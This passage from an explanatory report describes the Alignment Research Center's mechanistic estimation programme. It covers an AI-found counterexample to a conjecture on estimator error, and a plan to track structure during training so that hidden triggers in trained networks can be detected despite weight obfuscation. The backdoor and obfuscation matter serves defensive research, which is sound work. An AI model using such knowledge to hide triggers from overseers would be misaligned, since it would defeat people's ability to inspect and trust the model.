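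The Center's researchers also made a stronger conjecture. With *N* samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They conjectured that a structural method could always make this sum finite, which means beating sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. They hoped that AI systems could then search for good estimators by looking for this purely formal property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries to random functions, and makes the main version very likely false. The matching sampling principle is unaffected, because it requires only that a method do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues call the person-year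 they spent on the stronger conjecture a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem.

The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the current method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, whereas training can make specific, complicated departures important, and a hidden trigger would be one of these. The Center hopes to give the estimator "advice" that points out such structure, with a program updating the advice after every training step.

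The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, gives obfuscation as the reason to observe training as it happens. If someone can scramble finished weights so that they reveal nothing beyond the network's answers, no analysis of finished weights can work in every case. Recording each piece of structure as training adds it might avoid this problem. According to the account, the Center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

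The plan also needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no formula. The researcher proposes learning the distribution of these inputs from samples, since they weren't chosen to cause errors, and using structural analysis only for the network. The plan also requires a mathematically defined function to score the student's outputs. This function can be very slow, but the requirement again rules out a panel of human judges.
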